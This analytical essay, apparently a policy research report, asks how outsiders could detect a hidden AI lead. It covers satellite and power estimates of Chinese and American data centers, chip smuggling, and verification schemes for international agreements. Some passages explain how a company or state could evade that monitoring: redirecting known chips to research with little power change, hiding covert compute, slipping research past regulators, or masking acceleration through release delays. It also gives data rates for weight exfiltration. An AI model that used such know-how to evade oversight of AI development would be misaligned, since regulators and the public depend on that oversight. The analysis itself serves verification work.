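| December 2026 (forecast) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |

Epoch AI's cooling model gave 286 megawatts, which it multiplied by the reported share of racks in use in the area, about 76%, to get the final figure of 216. No satellite could have measured that share. The December date also relies on a written source, a local government notice from September that the fourth building had passed a completion check.

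Cottier and Bye also inferred the chips, assuming that each building holds whatever Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, and the estimated total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

That is still precise enough for the question they asked. They put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2, which has grown since, so the figure is now between 5% and 6%. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. A government could not use an estimate this rough to tell which of two similar Chinese sites was ahead, but it could rule out that Horinger rivals the largest American site.

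One well-measured site doesn't establish how much compute China has. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One of them is in Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists it at 123,000 H100-equivalents and describes the chips as "possibly" ByteDance's. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's total data center capacity, including non-AI sites, differ by a factor of 15. Their company, SemiAnalysis, sells a database meant to reduce this uncertainty, so it has an interest in emphasizing it, but the reasons it gives for the uncertainty are sound. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's capacity, rents nearly all of that share and publishes no accounts. Chinese builders also routinely finish 100-megawatt sites in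 under a year, which leaves less time to notice them. And Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud providers, so even a complete survey of data centers in China would miss part of the compute they use.

Announcements are no more reliable there than in Ajman. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reported in August that the energy company Envision had completed its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, with room for up to a million AI chips. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a tour in September, when the builders had delivered a first phase of 120 megawatts out of a planned 800 and the rest was still under construction. The campus also has no central chillers, so an analyst who identifies data centers by their chillers might misjudge it.

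### Capacity and capability

A government that wanted to know whether a rival was building its way to an AI lead could use satellite images, permits and power data to estimate the computing power of most large sites to within a factor of about two, and to watch new ones go up. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for electrical power every ten months since mid-2024.

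A software lead would not show up in satellite images, permits or power data. If training efficiency doubles every eight months, a year of ordinary progress lets the same data center do nearly three times as much. That gain is larger than the error in a good estimate of the data center's power. Even a thermal image would look the same, because the chips were already running hot.

Even accurate hardware estimates are a weak guide to who has the best models. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of the global model race, though one of its largest known sites has about an eighteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Chips rented abroad and the many smaller sites in China explain part of this, and Chinese developers may also get more out of each chip. Satellite images can't show how much each factor contributes, so a rival would have to study the models to find out.

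## Hiding new data centers compared with hiding research in known ones

A company can double the effective compute behind its research by doubling its chips or by getting twice as much out of the ones it has. Doubling the chips normally requires a new building, and many people outside the company would see some part of the project. The company can get more out of existing chips inside buildings that analysts have already photographed, and hardly anyone except its own staff has to know. So a software lead is much harder to detect than one built on new data centers. But governments have lost track of very large numbers of chips, and converting a known site to research leaves some traces.

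### What each approach needs, and who sees it

| Need | Who sees it if a company builds a new site | What changes if it redirects a known site |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers, factories, resellers, customs officers | Nothing, or a different use for the next delivery |
| Power | Utilities, grid operators, makers of turbines and transformers | Perhaps the pattern of use |
| Cooling | Satellites, equipment suppliers, water authorities | Nothing |
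| Land | Neighbors, local officials | Nothing |
| Builders | Contractors and their workers | Nothing |
| Money | Banks, investors, auditors | Less revenue from customers |

Few of these observers could recognize a secret AI project on their own. In *Are you secretly training AI?*, Cankaya argues that a developer might mask any one physical sign of a large site, such as power use or cooling, but that the site can be detected by checking several signs together. The argument is theoretical, without data. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests combining building permits, electricity use, job advertisements, satellite images and water records. Most of the databases it lists are American, so the method would work best in a country that already publishes many such records.

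Suppliers could unknowingly reveal a site. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's article for TIME, describes a report that suggests watching the waiting times for Chinese-made generators and transformers. If the waits grew for no obvious reason, China might be keeping the equipment for its own data centers.

In the United States, companies planning a data center usually hide their name, not the site. They sign nondisclosure agreements with local governments, and residents in dozens of places have known that someone wanted to build a data center without knowing who, according to NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025).

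Outsiders have lost track of many AI chips, even though only a few companies make them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025 in violation of American export controls, or about a third of China's compute. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news investigations provide specific evidence for nearly 300,000, less than half of the central estimate. 660,000 H100-equivalents would need very roughly 560 to 790 megawatts at the computing power per megawatt that Epoch AI finds in Omaha and at Colossus 2. Yet Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites on the scale of Horinger, which had about 81,000. If both findings are right, most of the smuggled chips are probably in places too small or too ordinary to stand out in satellite images.

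American investigators have a mixed record of detecting larger sites. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation into plans for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips and the construction of data centers in Xinjiang. Bloomberg interviewed people familiar with the US government's inquiries, and none said they had known about the construction. They also knew of no smuggling network able to gather 100,000 advanced chips in one place, and Nvidia said the size and complexity of data centers make smuggling extremely difficult. The investigators may therefore have missed either a real AI site or buildings that never got their chips.

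The United States seems to have detected a data center belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) cites a US official as saying that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that the United States believed DeepSeek had a data center full of them in Inner Mongolia. The United States was still unsure how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

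A company can also announce a site without saying where it is. In *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, James relays a 2026 report that Z.ai had started up a data center built entirely on Chinese chips, although the report's source gave no location, cost or construction timeline. A gigawatt would be almost six times the capacity running at Horinger in August. Either outsiders overlooked one of the largest AI data centers in China, or the project is smaller or less finished than the report claims, as Envision's campus in Ulanqab was.

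### How much computing power a government could hide

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, find existing ones through chipmakers' customer records, and move them all to data centers that each side could inspect. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who worked on parts of the scenario, says its authors expect to find about 98.5% of existing chips this way.

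The remainder could still be a lot of hardware. In a passage quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Colossus 2 has now. That figure fits the range only if the world in the scenario has more than 100 million H100-equivalents, so a site of that size would be unremarkable by then.

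"Unambiguous" is a demanding standard, and American officials might have strong suspicions much earlier. The median also leaves out the chance of discovery once the project is running. The AI Futures Project says its staff had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. One critic of *AI 2040*, in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread, thinks it more than 70% likely that spies would uncover such a project. The critic adds that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use, so the project's managers would have to keep finding replacements. The 70% is a guess, but the need for replacements is a good reason to expect the risk of discovery to continue after construction ends.

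The range also assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. Without a deal, many more chips could go missing. Chipmakers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide by late 2025, so Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling is about 4% of the total, three times the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The two figures measure different things, since the smuggled chips went to many buyers and not to one secret project, but they suggest that the AI Futures Project's estimate is low largely because of inspections and access to sales records.

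Alexander reports that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but this depends heavily on software. The AI Futures Project expects good algorithms, but not chips, to spread to a covert project, so it proposes holding back algorithmic progress while letting the world's supply of compute grow. If efficiency instead kept doubling every eight months, a training run that needs 1,000 megawatts today would need 125 two years later, close to the size at which Epoch AI says sites easily escape its notice. Better software would therefore also make new data centers easier to hide. Alexander expects such agreements to become impossible once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

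### The military complex in Beijing

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that China's new military complex could hide a campus for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person.

The Financial Times reported that the complex, in southwest Beijing, covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and has heavy security. It also reported signs of underground construction, which satellites can't monitor. Webster conjectures that the complex is an AI campus, noting that it has room to expand, that a military purpose would explain the guards, and that a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. These points suggest the site would suit a data center, but they aren't evidence that one is there.

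Webster acknowledges that a preliminary, non-specialist check found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing, but adds that China would try to conceal any evidence of a covert program. That is true, so we can learn little either way from finding nothing. Evidence about electricity would be more useful. A campus under Beijing as large as Colossus 2 would need more than a gigawatt and would have to release nearly all of it as heat. A lake might hide some of the heat, but it wouldn't hide the power lines and substations or explain why a command center needed so much electricity.

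Webster also argues that China would want one enormous site, because distance between chips slows training. That reason has become weaker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, points to the growing success of training spread over many smaller clusters. A government that can train this way might prefer ordinary buildings in several provinces to a complex that foreign newspapers were already writing about.

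### Turning a known site over to research

Now suppose a company has 500,000 chips, all at sites that analysts have already found. It takes half the chips that serve customers and gives them to its automated researchers. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

| Use | Chips before | Chips after | Average power per chip | Power before | Power after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 300,000 | 150,000 | 0.90 kW | 270 MW | 135 MW |
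| Research | 150,000 | 300,000 | 0.95 kW | 142.5 MW | 285 MW |
| Final training runs | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.05 kW | 52.5 MW | 52.5 MW |
| Total | 500,000 | 500,000 | | 465 MW | 472.5 MW |

Research goes from 30% of the chips to 60%, but total power rises by only 1.6%. If chips used slightly less power for research than for serving, total power would fall slightly. Either way, the change is far too small to show up in outsiders' estimates from cooling equipment, which measure a site's capacity rather than its daily use.

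Next, the researchers find a method that halves the computation each experiment needs. The company can now run four times as many experiments as before. To match that by building more capacity, it would need 450,000 more research chips. These would draw about 430 megawatts and cost around $20 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per H100-equivalent at Google's Omaha site. Outsiders would probably learn about the expansion before most of the chips were running.

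Unlike building data centers, redirecting chips is limited by the number of chips a company already has. Even if this company stopped serving customers altogether, it would have only 450,000 research chips, three times as many as it started with. Any further gain would have to come from better methods or from new hardware, and adding hardware would give outsiders another chance to notice.

### The traces that remain

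Customers are the outsiders most likely to notice if a company moves chips from serving them to research. A company that halved its serving capacity might slow its replies, lower its usage limits, raise prices or delay a new product. But a sudden rise in demand would have the same effects, so customers could easily mistake a research push for commercial success. Customers might also see no change. If the company's researchers halved the computation needed to answer a question, it could serve everyone with half the chips. A company that was still expanding could also assign its new chips to research. Its customers would keep the service they had, and only someone who knew how many chips had arrived would wonder why it wasn't improving faster.

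Financial records and contracts reveal somewhat more. Moving chips away from paying customers reduces revenue per chip, which investors might eventually see in the accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest financial audits and simple plausibility checks. For instance, they would be suspicious if a major AI company claimed to be spending $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. A claim that the compute was serving customers would be harder to question unless the number of customers was known.

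Many developers also rent their chips. Baker and colleagues think a cloud provider could reasonably be expected to detect a violation on its own hardware sooner than international inspectors would. The provider might see a tenant ask for different equipment or buy back capacity it had promised to someone else. Outsiders usually don't see these contracts.

The third kind of trace is the way power use changes over time. Customer demand rises and falls with the working day, while a large training run can draw steady power for weeks. Baker and colleagues say power measurements may make it possible to tell AI development from deployment, but are too coarse to show what kind of development is under way.

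A software takeoff would make it harder to tell research from customer use by a data center's power draw. Automated researchers are copies of a model reading and writing text, which is the same kind of computation as answering customers. 100,000 chips running AI researchers might use power in much the same pattern as 100,000 chips running a chatbot with unusually constant demand. Network traffic would differ more clearly, because answers to customers leave the building and the researchers' output mostly stays inside, but only someone with access to the company's network could measure that.

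### Why inspectors would find buildings more easily

Most proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements start from hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods for detecting unauthorized data centers and training runs above a compute limit. Baker and colleagues limit their work to "large-scale" compute use, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They chose to account for compute because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up too little physical space. They also wanted to avoid intruding on small computing clusters and personal computers.

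These reasons are sensible, but they omit much of what matters in a software takeoff. A new training method can come from many small experiments, without any large training run. A fixed limit on computation also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

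Rules about how companies use their chips could do more. In the system that Baker and colleagues describe, each company would confidentially declare its large clusters and the work it ran on them. Inspectors would then have to check four things:

- The company actually did the work it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- Its known data centers did no other large-scale work.
- It had no hidden data centers.

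For the first check, a trusted computer could rerun random pieces of the declared work and compare the results. The company in the example would have trouble passing if it declared 150,000 research chips and used 300,000, because the reruns would reveal research in work it had declared as answering customers. For the third, inspectors could use sensors to measure the chips' power use and check whether the declared tasks account for it. For the fourth, they could follow random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, since a government could put a data center underground or disguise it as another kind of building.

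This would let an agreement cover redirected research, but not with much precision. An error of 2% at a company with 500,000 chips is 10,000 chips, enough to count as large-scale by Baker and colleagues' definition. They think sensors are suitable when a small undeclared share is acceptable. They also expect that companies or states could get around the technical checks until researchers solve a long list of problems. Talking to staff would require less preparation, although automation could leave fewer people to ask.

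Others are more hopeful about the timetable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years, if they made a serious effort and installed special hardware. Alexander estimates that the equipment in *AI 2040* would take one to two years. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry start by building one fully verifiable data center. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's consent, which would be the only option if no agreement came in time.

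### Monitoring the research itself

An inspector who knew exactly how many chips a company used for research still wouldn't know what the research had found. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking total training computation, or the split between training and running models, isn't enough. It proposes that developers also get approval for models they use only internally. This would cover the models most likely to drive a software takeoff, though inspectors would see each one only after the discoveries behind it had been made.

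Governments could also restrict the experiments. Baker and colleagues mention rules on algorithmic research that uses a lot of compute, as a way to gain time that would have significant downsides. *AI 2040* goes further and proposes requiring companies to publish their research ideas, so that nobody could build a lead on a secret method, while regulators slow the most dangerous work.

One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread imagines how a company might get research past its regulator. An Indian company publishes a paper about data that makes its AI smoother to use, and the regulator approves. Academics feel that the model has also become smarter, though the standard tests don't show it, and they find the paper too vague to replicate. By the time American officials have raised this with their Indian counterparts, European and American companies are using something similar.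 The critic doubts that regulating research could slow progress by more than half and would rather control chips and factories, which are physical objects. The story is invented, but OpenAI's loss record supports the part about tests, since the capability indices showed no break when the company's pretraining sped up. One of the scenario's authors has also accepted that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation, not openness alone.

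*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a more modest proposal that needs no treaty. It proposes that companies disclose how far they have automated their own research, so that outside experts can model where that automation is going. It notes that OpenAI published the design, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020. Companies could also disclose the share of their chips they use for research, the figure that would most directly expose a data center redirected to research.

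## What products, published results and company conduct give away

Companies reveal a good deal about their AI without being required to, through the models they sell, the discoveries they announce, the prices they set and the people they hire. Unlike a satellite image, a product or a proof is direct evidence of what a model can do. But the company decides what to show and when, so outsiders see its abilities late and only in part.

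### Why a released model is only a lower bound

A company that sells a model can do at least what that model can do. It may also have a better model that it hasn't released, and it can run any model on a scale that few customers would pay for. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the public does.

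The delay before release has varied a lot:

| Model | Company has it | Outsiders learn of it | Ordinary customers can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, for comparison | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By July 2025 | July 2025 | Not for months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | March 26, 2026 | Not by mid-May |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By August 2026 | August 2026 | No release planned |
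| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | August 28, 2026, still in training | September 8, 2026 | Not when OpenAI announced it |

An OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students, shortly before the company launched GPT-5, a different model, in early August 2025. Acharya and Delaney wrote at the time, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, that OpenAI would keep the olympiad model, which was stronger at mathematics, inside the company for months. Anyone who tested GPT-5 on its first day and assumed it was OpenAI's best model would have been wrong, at least about mathematics.

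Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for 30 days when an accidental leak revealed it to outsiders, according to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic announced the model 12 days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model described "a striking leap" in benchmark scores, but most customers still couldn't use it.

That leap was hard to see in the scores of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic's best public score on Epoch AI's ECI was 155.0 in early February 2026 and 157.7 on May 28. Twelve days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The top score in the field has been rising about 14 points a year, so that increase equals about four months of progress. Anthropic's staff had probably been using much of the added ability since February. OpenAI had the higher public score all spring, but outsiders could not tell whether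 it was also ahead internally.

A change in release policy can therefore look like a change in the pace of research. Suppose a company gains 14 points a year and cuts its release delay from six months to two. Its public scores rise by nearly five extra points, although its researchers are working no faster. A company that was speeding up could hide some of the acceleration by lengthening its delay.

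It isn't clear that release delays are getting longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its training, while Fable 5 came out 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because these intervals start at different stages and the second involves two models. Progress was also slower in GPT-4's day, at about 6 ECI points a year, so seven months was worth 3.5 points. At the recent pace, 15 weeks is worth 4 points, so the gap in ability stayed about the same even though the delay roughly halved. If the pace doubled again, 15 weeks would be worth 8 points.

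### What the autumn's discoveries disclosed

Companies also disclose the abilities of unreleased models by publishing results from them. Earlier in 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI a week to solve ten unpublished research problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, Pachocki reported that an internal OpenAI model had probably solved at least five, after first claiming six.

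The disclosures in the autumn were much bigger. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, which settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI credited an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which it had been training since August 28. The public therefore learned of the model within 11 days of the start of its training, but took about nine months to learn that OpenAI's pretraining had sped up. OpenAI chose to reveal the model sooner, and said it published partly to inform the world about the pace of progress.

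The proof depended partly on scale. About 10,000 agents worked on it at once, and the successful effort took 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI used about 300 billion in total, including its attempts at other problems, which the programmer Simon Willison prices at $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Even if OpenAI had been selling the model, customers might not have discovered this ability, because hardly any of them would have spent that much on one question.

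The next case is better evidence about a model itself. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation on October 26, and Anthropic posted its own within about a day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, using 14 million output tokens. That is about 1/9,000 of the number OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes, and would cost about $700 at the price Willison used. The problems differ, and the count may leave out failed attempts, but any company could afford a run of that size.

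Anthropic had the algorithm for ten days before the public did. During that time, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow guessed in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that Claude was "maybe not as good at proving theorems" as OpenAI's unreleased model. This was a fair guess about the Claude he could use, but it compared Anthropic's product with OpenAI's internal model. Anthropic's own internal model had refuted the hypothesis five days earlier.

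OpenAI's paper is dated October 25. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes OpenAI's October 6 release of 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems, which would probably have included the refutation if OpenAI had already found it. So OpenAI most likely found its proof between October 6 and October 25. Anthropic found its own on October 16, so by this rough estimate neither company was more than about ten days ahead on this problem.

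A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI were close again. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that they published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the P ≠ NP conjecture, about four hours apart. The proofs reportedly have some similar ideas but different key steps, so it is unlikely that one company simply copied the other.

Then on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These cases suggest that neither company was far ahead of the other in mathematics and theoretical computer science that autumn.

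### Why near ties can mislead

Companies choose when to publish, and a rival's announcement can affect the choice. Once OpenAI had published its refutation, Anthropic would have gained little by waiting. A company that routinely withholds its discoveries until a rival announces the same thing will appear level with that rival, whether it made them a week or a year earlier. Anthropic's October date is valuable because it rules out a long wait in that one case.

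Companies also influence which problems their rivals work on, and two companies that act on the same rumors will tend to work on the same problems in the same weeks. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on September 1 because its researchers had heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They later realized that the rumor concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had actually solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI spent millions of dollars acting on a rumor that was based on an important result but wrong about what it was.

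Knowing that a problem has a solution makes it easier to solve, and seeing the solution helps more. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within days of the refutations. A company that publishes a result a week after another company may therefore be much less capable than the dates suggest, if it started from the first company's paper.

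Some results came from only one company. The difficulty of multiplying large matrices depends on an exponent, which Google DeepMind reduced to 2.37117 in August 2026 and OpenAI reduced to 2.25 in October. Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) credits both OpenAI and Anthropic with proving VP ≠ VNP, but credits OpenAI alone with proving soon afterwards that 2.25 is the best possible. OpenAI may have been ahead on this kind of problem, or Anthropic and Google may have used their chips for something else.

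### Discoveries that nobody counts

Outsiders can compare only the results that companies publish, and they usually don't know how many attempts failed. OpenAI's October release was an exception, because Fortnow could report that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. It solved 372, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700. Someone who saw only the successes might have expected the model to solve almost any problem.

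In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. A staff member who wasn't a mathematician had asked it to try. According to Anthropic, Claude first tried 650 ideas without success. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound, but no proof. The report gave outsiders some idea of what the model couldn't do, but that information was soon out of date, because mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof by November.

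Successes that companies keep secret are a bigger problem for anyone trying to measure a lead. A company has a strong reason to hide a training method that halves the cost of an experiment, because the method would help rivals a great deal. It can publish a proof about fluids for the prestige, since the proof would do little to help a rival train a better model. Published discoveries therefore come mostly from fields where companies gain least from secrecy, and two companies could have equally strong published proofs while one was well ahead in AI research.

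Because the cryptography findings were too dangerous to publish in full, Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm and withheld their methods and exact discovery dates. An outsider would need those dates to work out which company was ahead and by how much. The companies date the discoveries only to "recent months", so the gap could be a day or several months. They also don't say whether they found the same weaknesses.

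Outsiders couldn't easily judge how serious the findings were, either. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both descriptions could be correct, since secret government traffic needs protection for much longer than a shopping order.

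The companies' behavior is more informative. Both brought forward their own move to newer encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they probably wouldn't have done for a result of no practical importance. But they might be following the government's advice or preparing for what later models will find, so the earlier date doesn't establish how far either company has got.

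### Revenue, prices and rationed access

Revenue can grow rapidly because a company's models have become much better than its rivals', but also because of lower prices, better salespeople, or enough new chips to serve waiting customers. Anthropic's revenue was already growing very fast before its research sped up, so the growth rate would not have revealed the change.

Prices are just as ambiguous. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* gives the model's price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times that of Claude Opus 4.7. A company might charge that much because nobody else sells anything as good, or because the model is very large and expensive to run. A sudden price cut could come from a software breakthrough that made models cheaper to run, but also from cheaper chips or a price war.

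Anthropic also limited access to Mythos Preview to 12 founding partners and roughly 40 operators of critical infrastructure because, it said, the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz accepts this explanation and notes that the last company before Anthropic to initially withhold a new model from the public entirely was OpenAI, with GPT-2.

A company might also ration access because it is short of chips or wants to keep its best model for its own researchers. But Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it had never before done this for a model it wasn't selling commercially. A company trying to conceal a lead would have no reason to publish such an account, so the safety explanation is more convincing here than it would be from a company that rationed access and gave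 no details.

### Hiring, departures and silence

A freeze on hiring researchers is weak evidence that a company's AI can do research, since the company might also be short of money or have enough people. Continued hiring doesn't rule it out either. Anthropic's headcount looked normal in 2026, even if Cotra is right about how much research labor AI was adding. Recruitment of chip designers or factory engineers might be a better clue, since a company that had exhausted its software improvements would need them next, but so would any company that wanted cheaper chips.

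Several senior researchers leaving for the same rival might mean that the rival has something they want to work on, but researchers also leave over pay, politics or a quarrel with their manager. A rival learns much more from what new hires say about their old employer, though the September rumor is a reason to doubt such talk.

A lack of publications can be a clue to secret work if people expected research to be published. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. This clue is less useful with AI companies because they already publish so little about their methods. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes the companies as developing models in secret and announcing them only on release.

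A break in a regular flow of results would be easier to notice, but a few weeks without any would be weak evidence of anything. If OpenAI stopped publishing proofs, it might have put its agents to work on AI research, or found something that officials had asked it to keep quiet, or it might just be taking more care. After academics criticized its earlier releases, OpenAI asked outside experts to advise on how to publish the October 26 results, which takes time.

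### Whether a leader would keep selling its best models

The main reason to expect a lead to become visible is that research chips cost billions of dollars, and a model kept inside the company brings in no sales. Meanwhile, other companies keep improving their models. Between December 2025 and June 2026, a new model took the top public ECI score about every six and a half weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro held the record in December with 155.1. By mid-July, the Chinese company Moonshot was selling Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. If OpenAI had released nothing after GPT-5.2 Pro, it would probably have been selling a worse model than Moonshot's within seven months.

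This argument is strong for companies that are close together. It gets weaker as a lead grows, because a company only has to sell something better than its rivals do, which need not be its best model. A company two years ahead could release models that were eighteen months old and still win customers. Its products would improve steadily, its revenue would pay for more chips, and outsiders would see an ordinary leader about six months ahead.

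The best model might also be worth more to a company if used internally than if sold. In the same AI Frontiers essay, Acharya and Delaney argue that a company with sole access to an AI that speeds up research has "every reason to guard that advantage jealously", and that some important systems may never be released. Selling such a model would supply rivals with research labor and tie up chips that the company could use for its own experiments. Anthropic's Model 2 is an early example.

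How many chips a company moves from serving customers to research depends on how much the extra progress is worth. If those chips bring in $1 billion a month, moving them all to research means giving up $1 billion for every month they are away. If that brings the next model forward by only a week, the company loses money unless having the model a week sooner is worth more than the lost revenue. At an ordinary pace of progress, it rarely would be. In a fast software takeoff, the same chips might bring forward a year's worth of progress, and the company could decide to cover its costs from savings for a while.

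A company that lost sales by withholding its best models could also ask investors for money. They would want to know why it deserved more capital, and an honest answer would reveal its secret lead. A company with large cash reserves or a rich parent company could avoid asking, so Google would find it easier to withhold its best models than a start-up would.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns people who would delay releases for the sake of safety. It argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand and respond to it. Public release also puts strong models in more hands, which spreads power and lets outside researchers study them. If a government required six months of testing before a model went on sale but let the developer use it internally from the first day, the developer could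 spend those six months building the next model while customers and competitors still judged the company by its previous one.

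## Espionage as a way of finding out and of catching up

A company can hide its best model from customers by keeping it in-house, but the researchers who use it every day know what it can do. A spy who recruits one of them, or reads their messages, could learn things that no satellite image or product test would show. A rival that steals a training method can also use it, so the same theft might reveal a lead and help close part of it.

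### News, methods and weights

The easiest secret to obtain is that research has sped up. Most of the company's researchers would know, since they would see how much of their own work AI was doing. One of them could reveal it in a sentence, perhaps unintentionally, without anyone having to copy a file or get past a guard. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the American company Gladstone AI, describes Silicon Valley gossip as a surprisingly reliable guide to what is coming next in AI.

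This news is also the hardest to check, because a remark about speed comes with no evidence. The employee may be boasting, generalizing from a good week or repeating a colleague's claim. Even METR's team could not estimate Anthropic's speed-up precisely after eleven weeks inside the company. The rumor that prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort was partly wrong.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has tripled its pace, and an informant then says that it has. The informant would report a speed-up 80% of the time if there was one, and 20% of the time if there wasn't. The report should raise the rival's estimate only to 31%. A second independent informant of the same quality would raise it to 64%, and a third to 88%. But if all three heard it from the same engineer, the estimate should stay at 31%.

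A stolen method is easier to check, because the rival can train two small models, one with the method and one without, and compare them. The rival might still discard a valuable method, since some of the best ones help little in small runs. The spy also has to recognize which of thousands of documents matter before there is anything to test. If the method works, the rival gets the gain without doing the research, but the spy has to keep delivering new methods to keep the lead small.

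Stolen model weights are the strongest evidence of what a company can do, because the thief can run the model and test it. But they show the company's capabilities at only one point in time, so a rival would need a second theft some months later to measure how fast the company is progressing. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) points out that the files can run to terabytes, but that copying them is trivial for someone with unthrottled access. Copying two terabytes would take under four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but six months at one megabit per second. A company can therefore protect its weights by limiting how fast data can leave, but this would not protect a training method that fits on a few pages.

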